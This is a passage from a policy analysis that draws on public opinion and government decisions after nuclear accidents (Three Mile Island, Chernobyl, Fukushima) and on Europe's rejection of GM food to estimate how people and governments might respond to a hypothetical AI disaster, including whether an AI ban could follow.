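Kim and colleagues had used the same poll in 2013 to explain these differences and reached the odd conclusion that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. Latré and colleagues suspected the statistical method. The poll covered 23,331 people but only 41 countries, so the effective sample for any question about national circumstances was closer to 41. They used multilevel models, which separate differences between people from differences between countries, and most of the earlier findings disappeared or reversed. Bauer and colleagues then tried to replicate the results in 28 countries using polls actually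 taken before and after the accident.

| National factor | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Fukushima | Larger falls farther away | Larger falls closer to Japan | No reliable effect |
| Use of nuclear power | Smaller falls where its share was higher | No effect | Smaller falls in countries with reactors |
| Press freedom | Larger falls where the press was less free | No effect | Smaller falls where the press was less free |

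Even the distance effect that Latré and colleagues found disappears when they leave out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. They also found larger falls in countries that were building new reactors, where people were presumably already debating nuclear power, but that result depends on China and Russia. None of these factors is a safe basis for predicting which countries would react most strongly to an AI disaster.

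Another weakness of the 41-country poll is that people gave their "before" views from memory, after weeks of alarming news. Latré et al. and Bauer et al. both expect people in that position to exaggerate how much their views have changed. That is plausible, but the polls Bauer et al. collected show an average fall of about 9 points among people with an opinion, compared with 4.5 points in the recalled figures. The countries and questions differ, so the comparison doesn't settle whether people exaggerated.

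Bauer and colleagues think a country's history explains more. In the 11 countries with enough data, the size of the reaction to Chernobyl had a correlation of 0.84 with that of the reaction to Fukushima. The reaction to Three Mile Island predicted neither. Eleven countries are too few to support much theory, but the result suggests that people may learn from a first severe accident how to react to the next one. Across all countries with data, the median fall in acceptance after Chernobyl was about twice as large as after Fukushima and three times as large as after Three Mile Island.

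Even within one country, the public can react very differently to two accidents, as it did in Britain. Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, compared a survey of 1,822 British people in early 2010, before the Fukushima accident, with one of 2,050 in August 2011, after it. The share who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17% to 23%, and the share who wanted to shut them all immediately fell from 13% to 11%. The first survey was face to face and the second online, which could account for some of the change. But Wallard, Duffy and Cornick (2012), in *After Fukushima*, describe regular British polling in which support dipped in June 2011 and then rose to 3 points above its earlier level.

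The British public turned sharply against nuclear power after Chernobyl in 1986 but hardly at all after Fukushima in 2011. Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that some people blamed Fukushima on the earthquake and tsunami, which they did not expect in Britain, and that the absence of deaths from radiation reassured others. Chernobyl had also sent fallout over Britain. Physical distance may matter less than whether people think the same thing could happen to them. If an AI model that thousands of British companies use caused a blackout in the American Midwest, the British public would have trouble treating the blackout as a foreign problem.

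### Japan, Switzerland and China in later years

Inside Japan, fear rose much further. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation* (Takebayashi, Lyamzina and colleagues, 2017) cites a long-running survey in the Kansai region, several hundred kilometres from the plant. The share of respondents who were "quite" or "very" anxious about a nuclear accident rose from 38% in 2010 to 83% in July 2011, four months after the meltdowns. A different survey in the Tokyo area recorded a rise from 49.8% in January 2011 to 70.8% a year later.

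Trust in nuclear regulation was already low in Japan before the Fukushima accident, and it fell further afterwards. Poortinga and Aoyagi report that 19% of Japanese respondents agreed in January 2007 that current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power, and only 9% agreed in July 2011. Both surveys were face to face, with samples of 959 and 1,399 people. In Britain, trust in the government's regulation rose from 32% to 41% between 2005 and 2010, but nobody repeated that question after the accident. The evidence that Britain reacted differently from Japan is therefore mainly that British opinions of nuclear power stayed stable.

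Within Japan, too, distance had no simple effect. *Assessment of Radiation Risk Perception and Interest in Tritiated Water* reviews studies in which people living closest to a nuclear plant saw the least risk and those 10 to 20 kilometres away saw the most. In one study, residents of Tokyo and Osaka saw more nuclear risk than residents of Fukushima who had not had to evacuate. People living near a plant may see less risk because they know more about it, and many of them probably work there. Even so, in late 2025, 61% of people within 30 kilometres of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant told the prefectural government that the conditions for restarting it had not been met, according to Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025).

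Elsewhere, some of the change lasted for years. Switzerland's annual "Angstbarometer" asks about 700 people how much they worry about radioactive contamination, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011, after eight years between 4.9 and 5.3. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports surveys of between 657 and 1,013 people each year from 2012 to 2014. On a four-point scale where 4 means "against", the average opinion of nuclear energy was 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8. Opposition was softening very slowly, and the government had already decided on a phase-out. These surveys can't show how much of the change lasted, because nobody had asked the same question before the accident.

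Researchers surveyed people in one area of China before Fukushima, shortly after it, and again three years later. According to *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018), acceptance, trust and the perceived risks and benefits had all partly recovered by the third survey, and the groups whose acceptance had fallen most had also regained most. But more people opposed a plant in their own city than before the accident, and tolerance of serious incidents had fallen further.

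The longest record comes from the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization, which works with electricity companies to promote public understanding of nuclear power. Every year it surveys 1,200 people aged 15 to 79 across Japan. Since 2014 it has asked how the country should use nuclear power in the future.

| Japan should … | November 2014 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| expand nuclear power or return to its pre-2011 level | 10.1% | 18.3% |
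| use it for now but phase it out gradually | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| abolish it immediately | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| Don't know | 20.6% | 33.1% |

The demand for immediate abolition fell by 11 points and support for keeping or expanding nuclear power rose by 8, but the largest change was a 12.5-point rise in "don't know" answers. A third of the undecided said they did not know which information to believe. The share who called nuclear power untrustworthy had returned to about its level before the accident, although 55% still associated it with danger.

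Support for restarting existing reactors has recovered more strongly. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has asked every year since 2013 whether Japan should restart its idle reactors, and in the early polls only about 30% were in favour. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that supporters reached a majority for the first time in February 2023, by 51% to 42%, in a telephone survey of 1,181 people. The result in February 2026 was 51% to 35%, according to Sputnik's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

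*Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports less support in a poll by the news agency Jiji, with 44.7% for restarts, 26.1% against and the rest undecided or without an opinion. People were also more willing to use old plants than to build new ones. In an August 2022 Asahi poll cited in Jeong's *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*, 58% opposed new construction and 34% supported it. The public could likewise accept AI models already in use long before it accepts more powerful ones.

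### Carrying a shift to another baseline

Forecasting the reaction to an AI disaster requires applying these shifts to a different question with a different baseline. Adding percentage points doesn't work well, because a 15-point rise would increase a share of 45% by a third, but would quadruple a share of 5% and is impossible from 90%.

Log-odds avoid the problem. If *p* is the share of people who hold an opinion, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Gallup's local-plant question gives:

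- 45% against: odds of 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82, and log-odds of −0.20
- 60% against: odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50, and log-odds of 0.41

The shift of 0.61 multiplies the odds by 1.83. If 40% of Americans supported a moratorium on AI before the imagined blackout, the odds of support would be 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by 1.83 gives odds of 1.22, or 1.22 ÷ (1 + 1.22) = 55% support. The same shift would raise support from 10% to 17%, or from 70% to 81%.

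The table does the same for other surveys, in each case counting everyone who opposed nuclear power or did not support it.

| Survey | Before | After | Time between | Log-odds shift | A 40% baseline becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: against a local plant | 45% | 60% | 34 months | 0.61 | 55% |
| West Germany: against the nuclear programme | 46% | 69% | About 4 years | 0.96 | 64% |
| Britain: no new stations, or close existing ones | 53% | 75% | 2 months | 0.98 | 64% |
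| Japan: would not back new plants even if safer | 59% | 70% | 54 months | 0.48 | 52% |
| US after Fukushima: did not favour more nuclear power | 53% | 61% | 5 months | 0.33 | 48% |
| 41 countries after Fukushima: against nuclear energy | 49% | 53.5% | Recalled | 0.18 | 44% |

The Japanese figures come from Poortinga and Aoyagi, and the American ones after Fukushima from a Pew poll that Wallard and colleagues cite.

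The 34 months in the first row include the earlier turn against nuclear power, so 0.61 does not isolate the effect of Three Mile Island. With Harris's 56% from October 1978 as the baseline, the shift is 0.16, which would turn 40% into 44%. That comparison still mixes two pollsters, and the repeat of the Harris question suggests a shift near zero. Leaving out people with no opinion lowers Gallup's 0.61 to 0.53.

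Britain's shift of 0.98 is the most trustworthy of the large shifts, because so little time passed between the surveys. But it followed an accident that spread fallout across the continent, so it may apply only to a disaster that people feel has reached them. The method also assumes that a shift in log-odds is the same size at every baseline, which is convenient but may not always hold. If Renn is right about uncommitted people, two countries with 40% support for a moratorium could react very differently, depending on whether the other 60% oppose it or have never thought about it.

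Fear also can't substitute for policy opinion in this calculation. Anxiety in Kansai rose by 2.08 in log-odds, and a shift of that size would raise support for a moratorium from 40% to 84%. But the Japanese public's willingness to support safer new plants shifted by only 0.48 in log-odds. The questions, dates and regions differ, but people can become much more afraid of a technology without changing their views on policy nearly as much.

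### Why no single decay rate fits

The simplest model of fading opinion is exponential decay, in which the remaining shift halves at fixed intervals. The Harris series fits this model poorly. If 28% of the shift remained about four months after the first poll, it was halving roughly every two months. At that rate, only about 6% would have remained by January 1980, and supporters would have led by 24 or 25 points, but they led by 12. Fitting the curve to the January figure instead gives a half-life of about eleven months, and neither curve fits the autumn polls in which opponents were ahead.

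News about the old accident can revive the reaction, as the commission's report apparently did in October 1979, and scandals can revive it long afterwards. In 2026, just when Japanese opinion had become more favourable, the leaders of Chubu Electric Power resigned over years of falsified earthquake data for two reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*. Inquiries, trials and leaked emails would probably keep interrupting the recovery after an AI disaster too, especially if the company had first blamed foreign hackers.

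A new accident can undo the recovery completely. Support for cutting back American nuclear operations had fallen from 66% to 55% by 1980, but Gallup found it at 66% again in June 1986. AI incidents are likely to be more frequent than reactor accidents, which came years apart, so opinion might not have time to recover between them.

Energy prices pushed opinion in both directions. Renn attributes the quick recovery of support for nuclear power in West Germany after Three Mile Island to the Iranian crisis of 1979. Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026) links Japan's recovery to high electricity bills, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the electricity that AI is expected to need. In the United States, support fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% about five years later, which Gallup attributed mainly to cheap oil and gas making nuclear power seem less necessary. Changes in how much people think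 they need the technology therefore explain some of what looks like forgetting or lasting fear.

Public opinion can also shift as younger generations replace older ones. In 2024, 41% of Japanese people under 25, who were eleven or younger when the Fukushima accident happened, had no opinion on the future of nuclear power, compared with 24% of people over 65. In 2021, 12.5% of over-65s wanted immediate abolition, compared with 2.6% of under-25s. But by 2024 the figure for over-65s had fallen to 6.7%. Three years is too short for people dying or turning 65 to explain a drop that large, so most of it must have come from people changing their minds.

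## Why some countries gave up nuclear power after an accident and others did not

After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose in every Western country where pollsters measured it, but only Italy closed all its working reactors within a few years, while France kept building new ones. A shift in opinion is evidently not enough to produce a ban. Comparing how governments responded to the same accidents gives some idea of what else is needed.

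### Germany from protest to law

*The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) traces Germany's decision to give up nuclear power back to the early 1970s, long before Fukushima. Jewell (2017) describes a widespread story that instead presents the decision as a bold response to the accident.

In 1975 opponents occupied the building site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in West Germany, for nine months. They included both left-wing academics and conservative farmers, which gave them influence in more than one party. In 1981 about 50,000 people rallied against another plant at Brokdorf. Opponents lost most of their lawsuits, but the governments of the German states had a say in licensing. The courts upheld the first licence for Wyhl, but the state government still refused to issue the others because the protests continued. A company finished an experimental reactor at Kalkar,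 but it never ran because the state government there changed its mind and withheld the operating licence.

The Greens, who had grown largely out of this movement, entered the national parliament in 1983 and introduced a bill to close every nuclear installation immediately. Parliament rejected it. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats, one of the two main parties, dropped their support for nuclear power and introduced their own bill, which the governing conservatives and liberals voted down. The Social Democrats and Greens won power together in 1998, and in 2002 they passed a law that banned new plants and limited the total electricity each existing reactor could produce to about 32 years' worth.

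In December 2010, a conservative-liberal government weakened Germany's nuclear phase-out law by letting reactors built before 1980 run for about 8 more years and newer ones for about 14. In return, the companies paid a tax on nuclear fuel. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chancellor Angela Merkel had said in 2006 that it was absurd to shut down safe plants, but she suspended the extension three days after the Fukushima disaster. The government ordered the seven oldest reactors to stop for three months and kept an eighth, already out of service, offline. None of the eight restarted. By the end of July 2011, less than five months after the accident, a new law had cancelled the extension and set final closing dates.

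Under Germany's 2002 law, a reactor that opened in 1989 would have closed in about 2021. The 2010 law moved that to about 2035, and the 2011 law, passed after the Fukushima accident, moved it back to 2022. The newest reactors therefore lost about 13 years compared with the law in force on the day of the accident, but none compared with the law that had applied until three months earlier. The extension might not have lasted anyway, because the Social Democrats and Greens had promised to reverse it if they returned to power. The clearest effects of the accident were the immediate closure of the oldest reactors and the conservatives' turn against nuclear power, which left no large party to defend it.

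Hockenos (2011), in *Germany's nuclear endgame*, attributes Germany's decision to leave nuclear power to almost forty years of anti-nuclear campaigning. Winter, who had been a lawyer in nuclear cases, also emphasises the movement but doubts that Germany would have made the decision without both Chernobyl and Fukushima. He adds that the government could follow public opinion because renewable energy could replace the lost electricity and offered the power companies another business. The companies still sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

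### What voters could choose

In Sweden, the Centre Party had opposed nuclear power since 1973, and a dispute over it brought down the government in October 1978. The Three Mile Island accident happened the following March, less than six months before an election. According to Loennroth, the opposition Social Democrats did not want to fight the election over nuclear power, and a promise to hold a referendum removed the issue from the campaign. *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, a doctoral dissertation based on internal government documents, likewise concludes that political strategy explains the referendum better than anything politicians had learned from the accident.

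Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980. According to NTI's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out*, the vote was only advisory and had no option to keep nuclear power permanently. Two of the three options, which together won 58%, allowed the country to finish the reactors it was building and use them for their working lives. The third, to close all reactors within ten years, won 39%. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. Sweden had six working reactors at the time of the vote and twelve by 1985.

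Italian referendums can only repeal existing laws, and they count only if more than half of the electorate votes. In November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, Italians voted on the government's power to choose sites for plants, payments to the towns that accepted them, and the state electricity company's nuclear projects abroad. Between 72% and 81% voted for repeal. None of the questions was about closing the working reactors, but politicians took the result as a vote to close them, and the last two closed in 1990. In 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government was planning a return to nuclear power when the Fukushima accident happened. Three months later 94% voted against the plan, on a turnout of about 55%. Italians voted the same day on whether to repeal a law that helped Berlusconi avoid criminal trials, so some people probably turned out to vote against him.

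In referendums on specific proposals, Swiss voters accepted a halt to new nuclear plants but refused to give up those already working. In September 1990, 54.5% approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants, and on the same day 53% rejected a complete phase-out. In November 2016, 54% rejected a proposal to close reactors after 45 years. Six months later, 58% approved an energy law that banned new plants but let existing ones run for as long as the regulator considered them safe.

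After Fukushima, Britain held no referendum, and an official review judged a similar accident extremely unlikely in northern Europe. The government kept planning 16 gigawatts of new nuclear plants. *Fukushima's positive legacy* (The Conversation, 2013) reports that China stopped its construction programme and then restarted it on a smaller scale, and that France elected a Socialist government that had promised to consider a phase-out. France later passed a law to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity to half, but closed only one plant before abandoning that target.

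### Testing the explanations

The table gives the main decisions. The doses come from *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) and are averages over 50 years in millisieverts, a unit of radiation exposure. The shares of electricity are approximate.

| Country | After which accident | Nuclear share of electricity | Dose from fallout | Referendum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
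| Sweden | Three Mile Island | 25% | None | 1980 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Italy | Chernobyl | 5% | 0.91 | 1987 | Closed all plants |
| Sweden | Chernobyl | 45% | 1.11 | No | Kept the 2010 deadline |
| West Germany | Chernobyl | 30% | 0.95 | No | Continued |
| Britain | Chernobyl | 20% | 0.26 | No | Continued |
| France | Chernobyl | 70% | 0.22 | No | Continued |
| Germany | Fukushima | 22% | Negligible | No | Phase-out by 2022 |
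| Switzerland | Fukushima | 40% | Negligible | 2017 | Banned new plants |
| Italy | Fukushima | 0% | Negligible | 2011 | Rejected a return |
| Britain | Fukushima | 16% | Negligible | No | Continued |
| France | Fukushima | 75% | Negligible | No | Continued |
| China | Fukushima | 2% | Negligible | No | Paused, then resumed |

Fallout explains public opinion much better than it explains policy. Hohenemser and Renn found that opposition rose more in Western countries that received higher doses, with a correlation of 0.82 just after Chernobyl and 0.79 a year later. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic 2023) compared Swedish municipalities and found that voters in areas with heavy fallout also turned more against nuclear power. But Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, while Sweden and West Germany, which had higher average doses, did not. Sweden made plans to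 shut two reactors early and then dropped them. Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, which put almost no radiation on German soil.

A country that gets most of its electricity from reactors has an obvious reason to keep them, and France has done so. Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, also found a lock-in effect in data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, with existing nuclear capacity tending to lead to more. Among countries with lower shares, though, the share predicts little about whether they keep nuclear power. Britain and China continued with smaller shares than Germany had. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 even though it got more than half of its electricity from reactors.

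Dependence on nuclear power may also affect what governments tell people. Hohenemser and Renn found that countries with more nuclear power did less to protect their citizens from Chernobyl's fallout. They suggested that the French authorities, for example, did not want to cause alarm about their own plants. The correlation was weak, at 0.36, and disappeared once they accounted for radiation dose and public opposition.

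Every country in the table that adopted a phase-out had an organised antinuclear movement beforehand, but so did France. A movement also seems to need a part of government it can influence. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of a French reactor at Malville, where one protester died, and the company still built the reactor. French protesters faced a centralised government, while German protesters could win over a state government with the power to withhold a licence.

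In all four cases in the table where a country held a referendum, it also restricted nuclear power, though this was partly because of how politicians worded the questions. But in September 1980, eighteen months after Three Mile Island, voters in Maine decided by 59% to 41% to keep their state's only nuclear plant open. And Germany passed its phase-out without a referendum.

In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on nuclear policy in Western Europe, Müller, Thurner and Schulze put more weight on the large parties. They argue that these parties changed their positions when government office was at stake, so nuclear policy was not simply the result of a fight between the industry and the Greens. This fits Sweden, where the Social Democrats wanted to keep nuclear power out of an election, and Germany, where the government feared heavy losses in state elections only weeks away. It also fits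 Britain in 2011, where Labour and the Conservatives both wanted new reactors, so voters who opposed them could not turn to either party. The theory would be more convincing if somebody had used it to predict a reversal, since it is easy to find a party advantage after the event.

Competing industries may have helped to turn fear into policy. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that American fossil-fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress after Chernobyl, and that a given member was more likely to vote against nuclear power after receiving more of this money. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to make antinuclear speeches. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that nuclear investment slowed more in democracies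 with large fossil-fuel reserves. But Italy and Sweden, which have little coal or oil, voted against nuclear power, while coal-rich Britain kept it.

Makarin and colleagues found that the worldwide slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl came mainly from democracies. In 1986 democracies were also the richest countries and had the most reactors, so elections may not fully explain the slowdown.

The best single comparison is between Germany's responses to Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Chernobyl was the worse accident and contaminated German farmland, yet the national government kept the country's reactors. By 2011, when it decided to close them, one main party had opposed nuclear power for 24 years, civil servants and companies had already worked under a phase-out law, and wind and solar power were growing quickly. Chernobyl had helped turn that party against nuclear power, so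 part of the accident's effect on German law came 16 years later, in the phase-out of 2002. A study that ended two years after Chernobyl would have recorded almost no effect.

### The United States after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry began to decline before the Three Mile Island accident, although people most often cite the American case as proof that an accident can kill an industry. Utilities ordered their last reactor of that era in 1978, the year before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) calculates that 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

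Utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by about 3%. Koomey shows in an earlier essay on the same question that this left utilities with 30% to 41% more capacity than they needed at peak demand from 1975 to 1984, compared with the 15% to 20% they usually aim for. Utilities had also started building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law then opened the market to independent power producers, which made it riskier to spend a decade building one large plant.

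The accident made matters worse for reactors still under construction, because regulators brought in new safety requirements and companies had to change half-built plants. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to finish, perhaps because they were far enough along in 1979 to be hard to alter, though Koomey calls this evidence suggestive. Delay was also expensive because interest rates peaked at around 20%. On $1 billion of debt, a two-year delay adds $440 million in interest at 20%, compared with about $124 million at 6%. Since the extra cost depends on the delay and the interest rate together, nobody can divide it neatly between the accident and the economy.

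After 1980 a reactor also needed a workable plan for evacuating the surrounding area, which gave local governments a way to stop a plant. Suffolk County, on Long Island near New York City, decided that no safe evacuation was possible around the Shoreham reactor and refused to help plan one. The utility finished the plant at a cost of about $6 billion but never operated it commercially.

Researchers disagree about how much the Three Mile Island accident affected nuclear power, partly because they count different things. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Makarin and colleagues describe that fleet as growing rapidly until Chernobyl, despite Three Mile Island. Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors before 1979, but reactors ordered years earlier kept opening through the 1980s. Csereklyei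 looked at construction starts and found a lasting effect in the United States but none worldwide. Most plausibly, the industry's boom was already over, and the accident made unfinished reactors more expensive and a revival much harder. France, West Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of their own.

Three Mile Island may have done so much damage to the nuclear industry because the industry was already weak. If so, a similar AI disaster might do less damage to AI companies, because demand for AI and investment in it were growing quickly in 2026.

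### Conditions for a ban on advanced AI

Comparing a few countries can disprove a simple rule. In November 1978, before any of the three accidents, Austria voted not to open its only nuclear plant, so a country can give up nuclear power without a disaster. France shows that a disaster and a protest movement together do not always lead to a phase-out. But twelve decisions by seven countries cannot show how much each condition matters, especially when the conditions tend to occur together. The decisions are also not independent, because governments watched one another, and in Germany, Italy and Sweden earlier decisions influenced later ones.

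With that caution, the German case suggests that a ban on advanced AI would be much more likely if a major party already supported one and had a bill ready. Merkel's government could act within months because it was mostly restoring a law that officials and companies already understood. If Congress had to write an AI ban from scratch after the imagined blackout, it would have to decide which systems the ban covered, who would enforce it and whether companies deserved compensation.

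Timing would matter too, because candidates would have most of a year between the imagined blackout and the November election to change their positions. But competition between parties makes a ban more likely only if one of them is willing to propose one, and in Britain neither main party was.

The United States has no national referendums, but about half of the states let citizens put laws on the ballot. Judging by the Swiss votes, a measure to pause development of more powerful models would probably do better than one to switch off models that people already use. State and local officials could also refuse permits for data centres, much as German states refused licences and Suffolk County refused to plan an evacuation. That might slow AI companies even if Congress did nothing, although the companies could build elsewhere.

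Germany closed its nuclear reactors even though its neighbours kept theirs. Clean Energy Wire's *Why is Germany phasing out nuclear power* reports that the German environment ministry still considered the neighbours' reactors a severe risk to Germany in 2023. A national ban on AI faces a similar objection, that foreign laboratories would ignore it. The objection is stronger for AI, because a country that gives up nuclear power can import electricity and loses little military or economic advantage to its neighbours.

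A nuclear ban may not match what the public wants by the time it takes full effect. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, when most polls showed that a majority wanted to keep them running longer, according to OSW, a research centre in Warsaw. Sweden instead abandoned its phase-out. Its 2010 deadline passed with ten reactors still running, and the country now plans to build new ones, according to *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026).

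## How Europe came to reject genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered. Europeans rejected it without any accident comparable to Chernobyl, which turned people against nuclear power. Many accounts attribute the rejection to mad cow disease (BSE), a disaster elsewhere in the food industry that had nothing to do with genetic modification. If these accounts are right, a disaster can lead people to reject a technology that played no part in it, and an AI company could suffer badly for a competitor's failure.

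### Eight months in 1996

British vets identified BSE in 1986. It spread because cattle feed contained the remains of other cattle. Officials expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar sheep disease that does not seem to infect people. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to calm people's fears, an episode the BBC later called infamous.

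On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By October 2000 more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government had not lied. The government believed the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. But it did not tell the public when scientists began to take the risk more seriously, and some of its assurances did not mention that beef was safe only if the industry followed certain precautions. The Inquiry considered these assurances a significant reason why people felt betrayed in 1996. People also lost confidence in what the government told them about risk in general, so distrust could have spread from beef to other foods.

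That autumn, American farmers harvested their first large crop of GM soya, modified to survive a common weedkiller. Exporters mixed it with ordinary soya and shipped it to Europe, where manufacturers put it in processed food without labelling it. European shoppers began eating GM soya about eight months after the beef announcement and had no practical way to avoid it.

Two British supermarket chains had already begun selling a GM tomato purée in February 1996, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well for more than two years, right through the beef crisis. So the BSE announcement did not immediately put British people off GM food, at least when they could choose it and it saved them money.

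### From campaigns to prohibition

Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in early 1997, soon after the EU had approved it, and that April more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned across Europe. News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, added to public unease in February 1997. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how press coverage of Dolly moved within three days from cloning animals for medicine to eugenics and designer babies.

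In Britain, supermarkets acted before the government did. A small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that it would stop using GM ingredients. Birks (2000), in *GM Foods*, recalls ten days of sensational headlines in February 1999. The larger chains soon withdrew GM products too. In Gaskell's view, they did so more to protect their competitive position than because of safety. But people in focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years.

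A few worried customers can lead a supermarket to ban GM ingredients, as some invented figures show. Suppose a supermarket makes £2 billion a year from its customers before overheads, and 3% of them would shop elsewhere to avoid GM ingredients. Keeping the ingredients puts £60 million a year at risk. If replacing them costs £20 million, the supermarket should withdraw them, even though 97% don't care enough to change shops. No customer would change shops to get GM soya, so the supermarket loses nothing else by withdrawing it.

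The EU stopped approving new GM crops and foods after 1998, though no law required it to. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not push approvals through. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* quotes the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, as saying that Europeans did not want GM food whatever the research showed.

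The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's moratorium on approvals in 2003. The EU adopted new labelling rules that year and resumed approvals in May 2004 with a type of sweetcorn. In 2006 a trade panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

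The ruling did little to bring GM crops to European fields. In 2010 six countries still had bans, according to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), and the EU had approved only two GM crops for cultivation. European farmers grew about 95,000 hectares of GM crops in 2009, less than 0.1% of the world total.

A 2015 law then let governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land-use planning. Within months, 17 countries and four regions had opted out.

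These bans covered growing GM crops, while imports continued. Europe removed GM food where shoppers could see it and alternatives were cheap, but its livestock farmers depended on imported GM soya and still feed their animals millions of tonnes of it every year. The resulting meat, milk and eggs need no GM label.

### Testing BSE as the cause

The EU's Eurobarometer polls asked people whether they would encourage GM food. The table shows the percentage of people with an opinion who said they would, in eight of the countries the European Commission tracked.

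| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| Britain | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |

Gaskell used a stricter measure of opposition for 1996 and 1999, counting only people who called GM food useless, risky and morally unacceptable and who were against encouraging it. Among respondents whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, opponents rose from 39% to 53%. That is a shift of 0.57 in log-odds, nearly as large as the American shift against local nuclear plants between 1976 and 1979. But these percentages exclude about half of the respondents. Among all respondents, consistent opponents rose only from 20%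 to 24%, while consistent supporters fell from 32% to 21%, so much of the change came from supporters becoming unsure or giving mixed answers.

Gaskell suggests that BSE and other food scares may have made people more sensitive about what they ate. The Eurobarometer figures allow some rough tests of this, but they can't show the immediate effect of the beef announcement because the 1996 survey took place in the autumn, months after it.

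BSE does not seem to have been the main cause. Britain had nearly all the human deaths and infected cattle, but in 1999 its opposition to GM food was 53% on Gaskell's measure, the same as the EU average. Opposition was 81% in Greece, which had not found any BSE in its cattle. Gaskell thinks an intensive national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts among other things, may explain the Greek result. By 2010 Britain had the highest support for GM food in the EU.

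A wider comparison offers some evidence for the BSE theory, but the result depends on which countries are included. In the seven countries in the full Eurobarometer series that had found BSE in their own herds by 1999, support fell by an average of 14 points between 1996 and 1999. In the other nine it fell by an average of 7. But four of those nine, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, had less support to lose because it was already below 40%. The average fall in the other five was 12 points, though Greece alone accounts for nearly half of their total.

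Germany and Spain found their first home-grown cases of BSE in late 2000, and Italy in early 2001. In Germany, beef sales collapsed and two ministers resigned. Yet between 1999 and 2002 support for GM food fell by only 2 points in Germany and 7 in Italy, and rose by 3 in Spain. The largest falls in Germany and the Netherlands, 18 and 25 points, came between 2002 and 2005, which is very late for a reaction to a 1996 announcement.

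Distrust may have helped to start the rejection but not to sustain it. The European Commission's survey team thought that by 2010 Europe had largely recovered from the crisis of confidence that followed BSE, the use of contaminated blood and other regulatory failures of the 1990s. Yet support for GM food was still falling in most of the countries with long survey records.

### Weak benefits and earlier opposition

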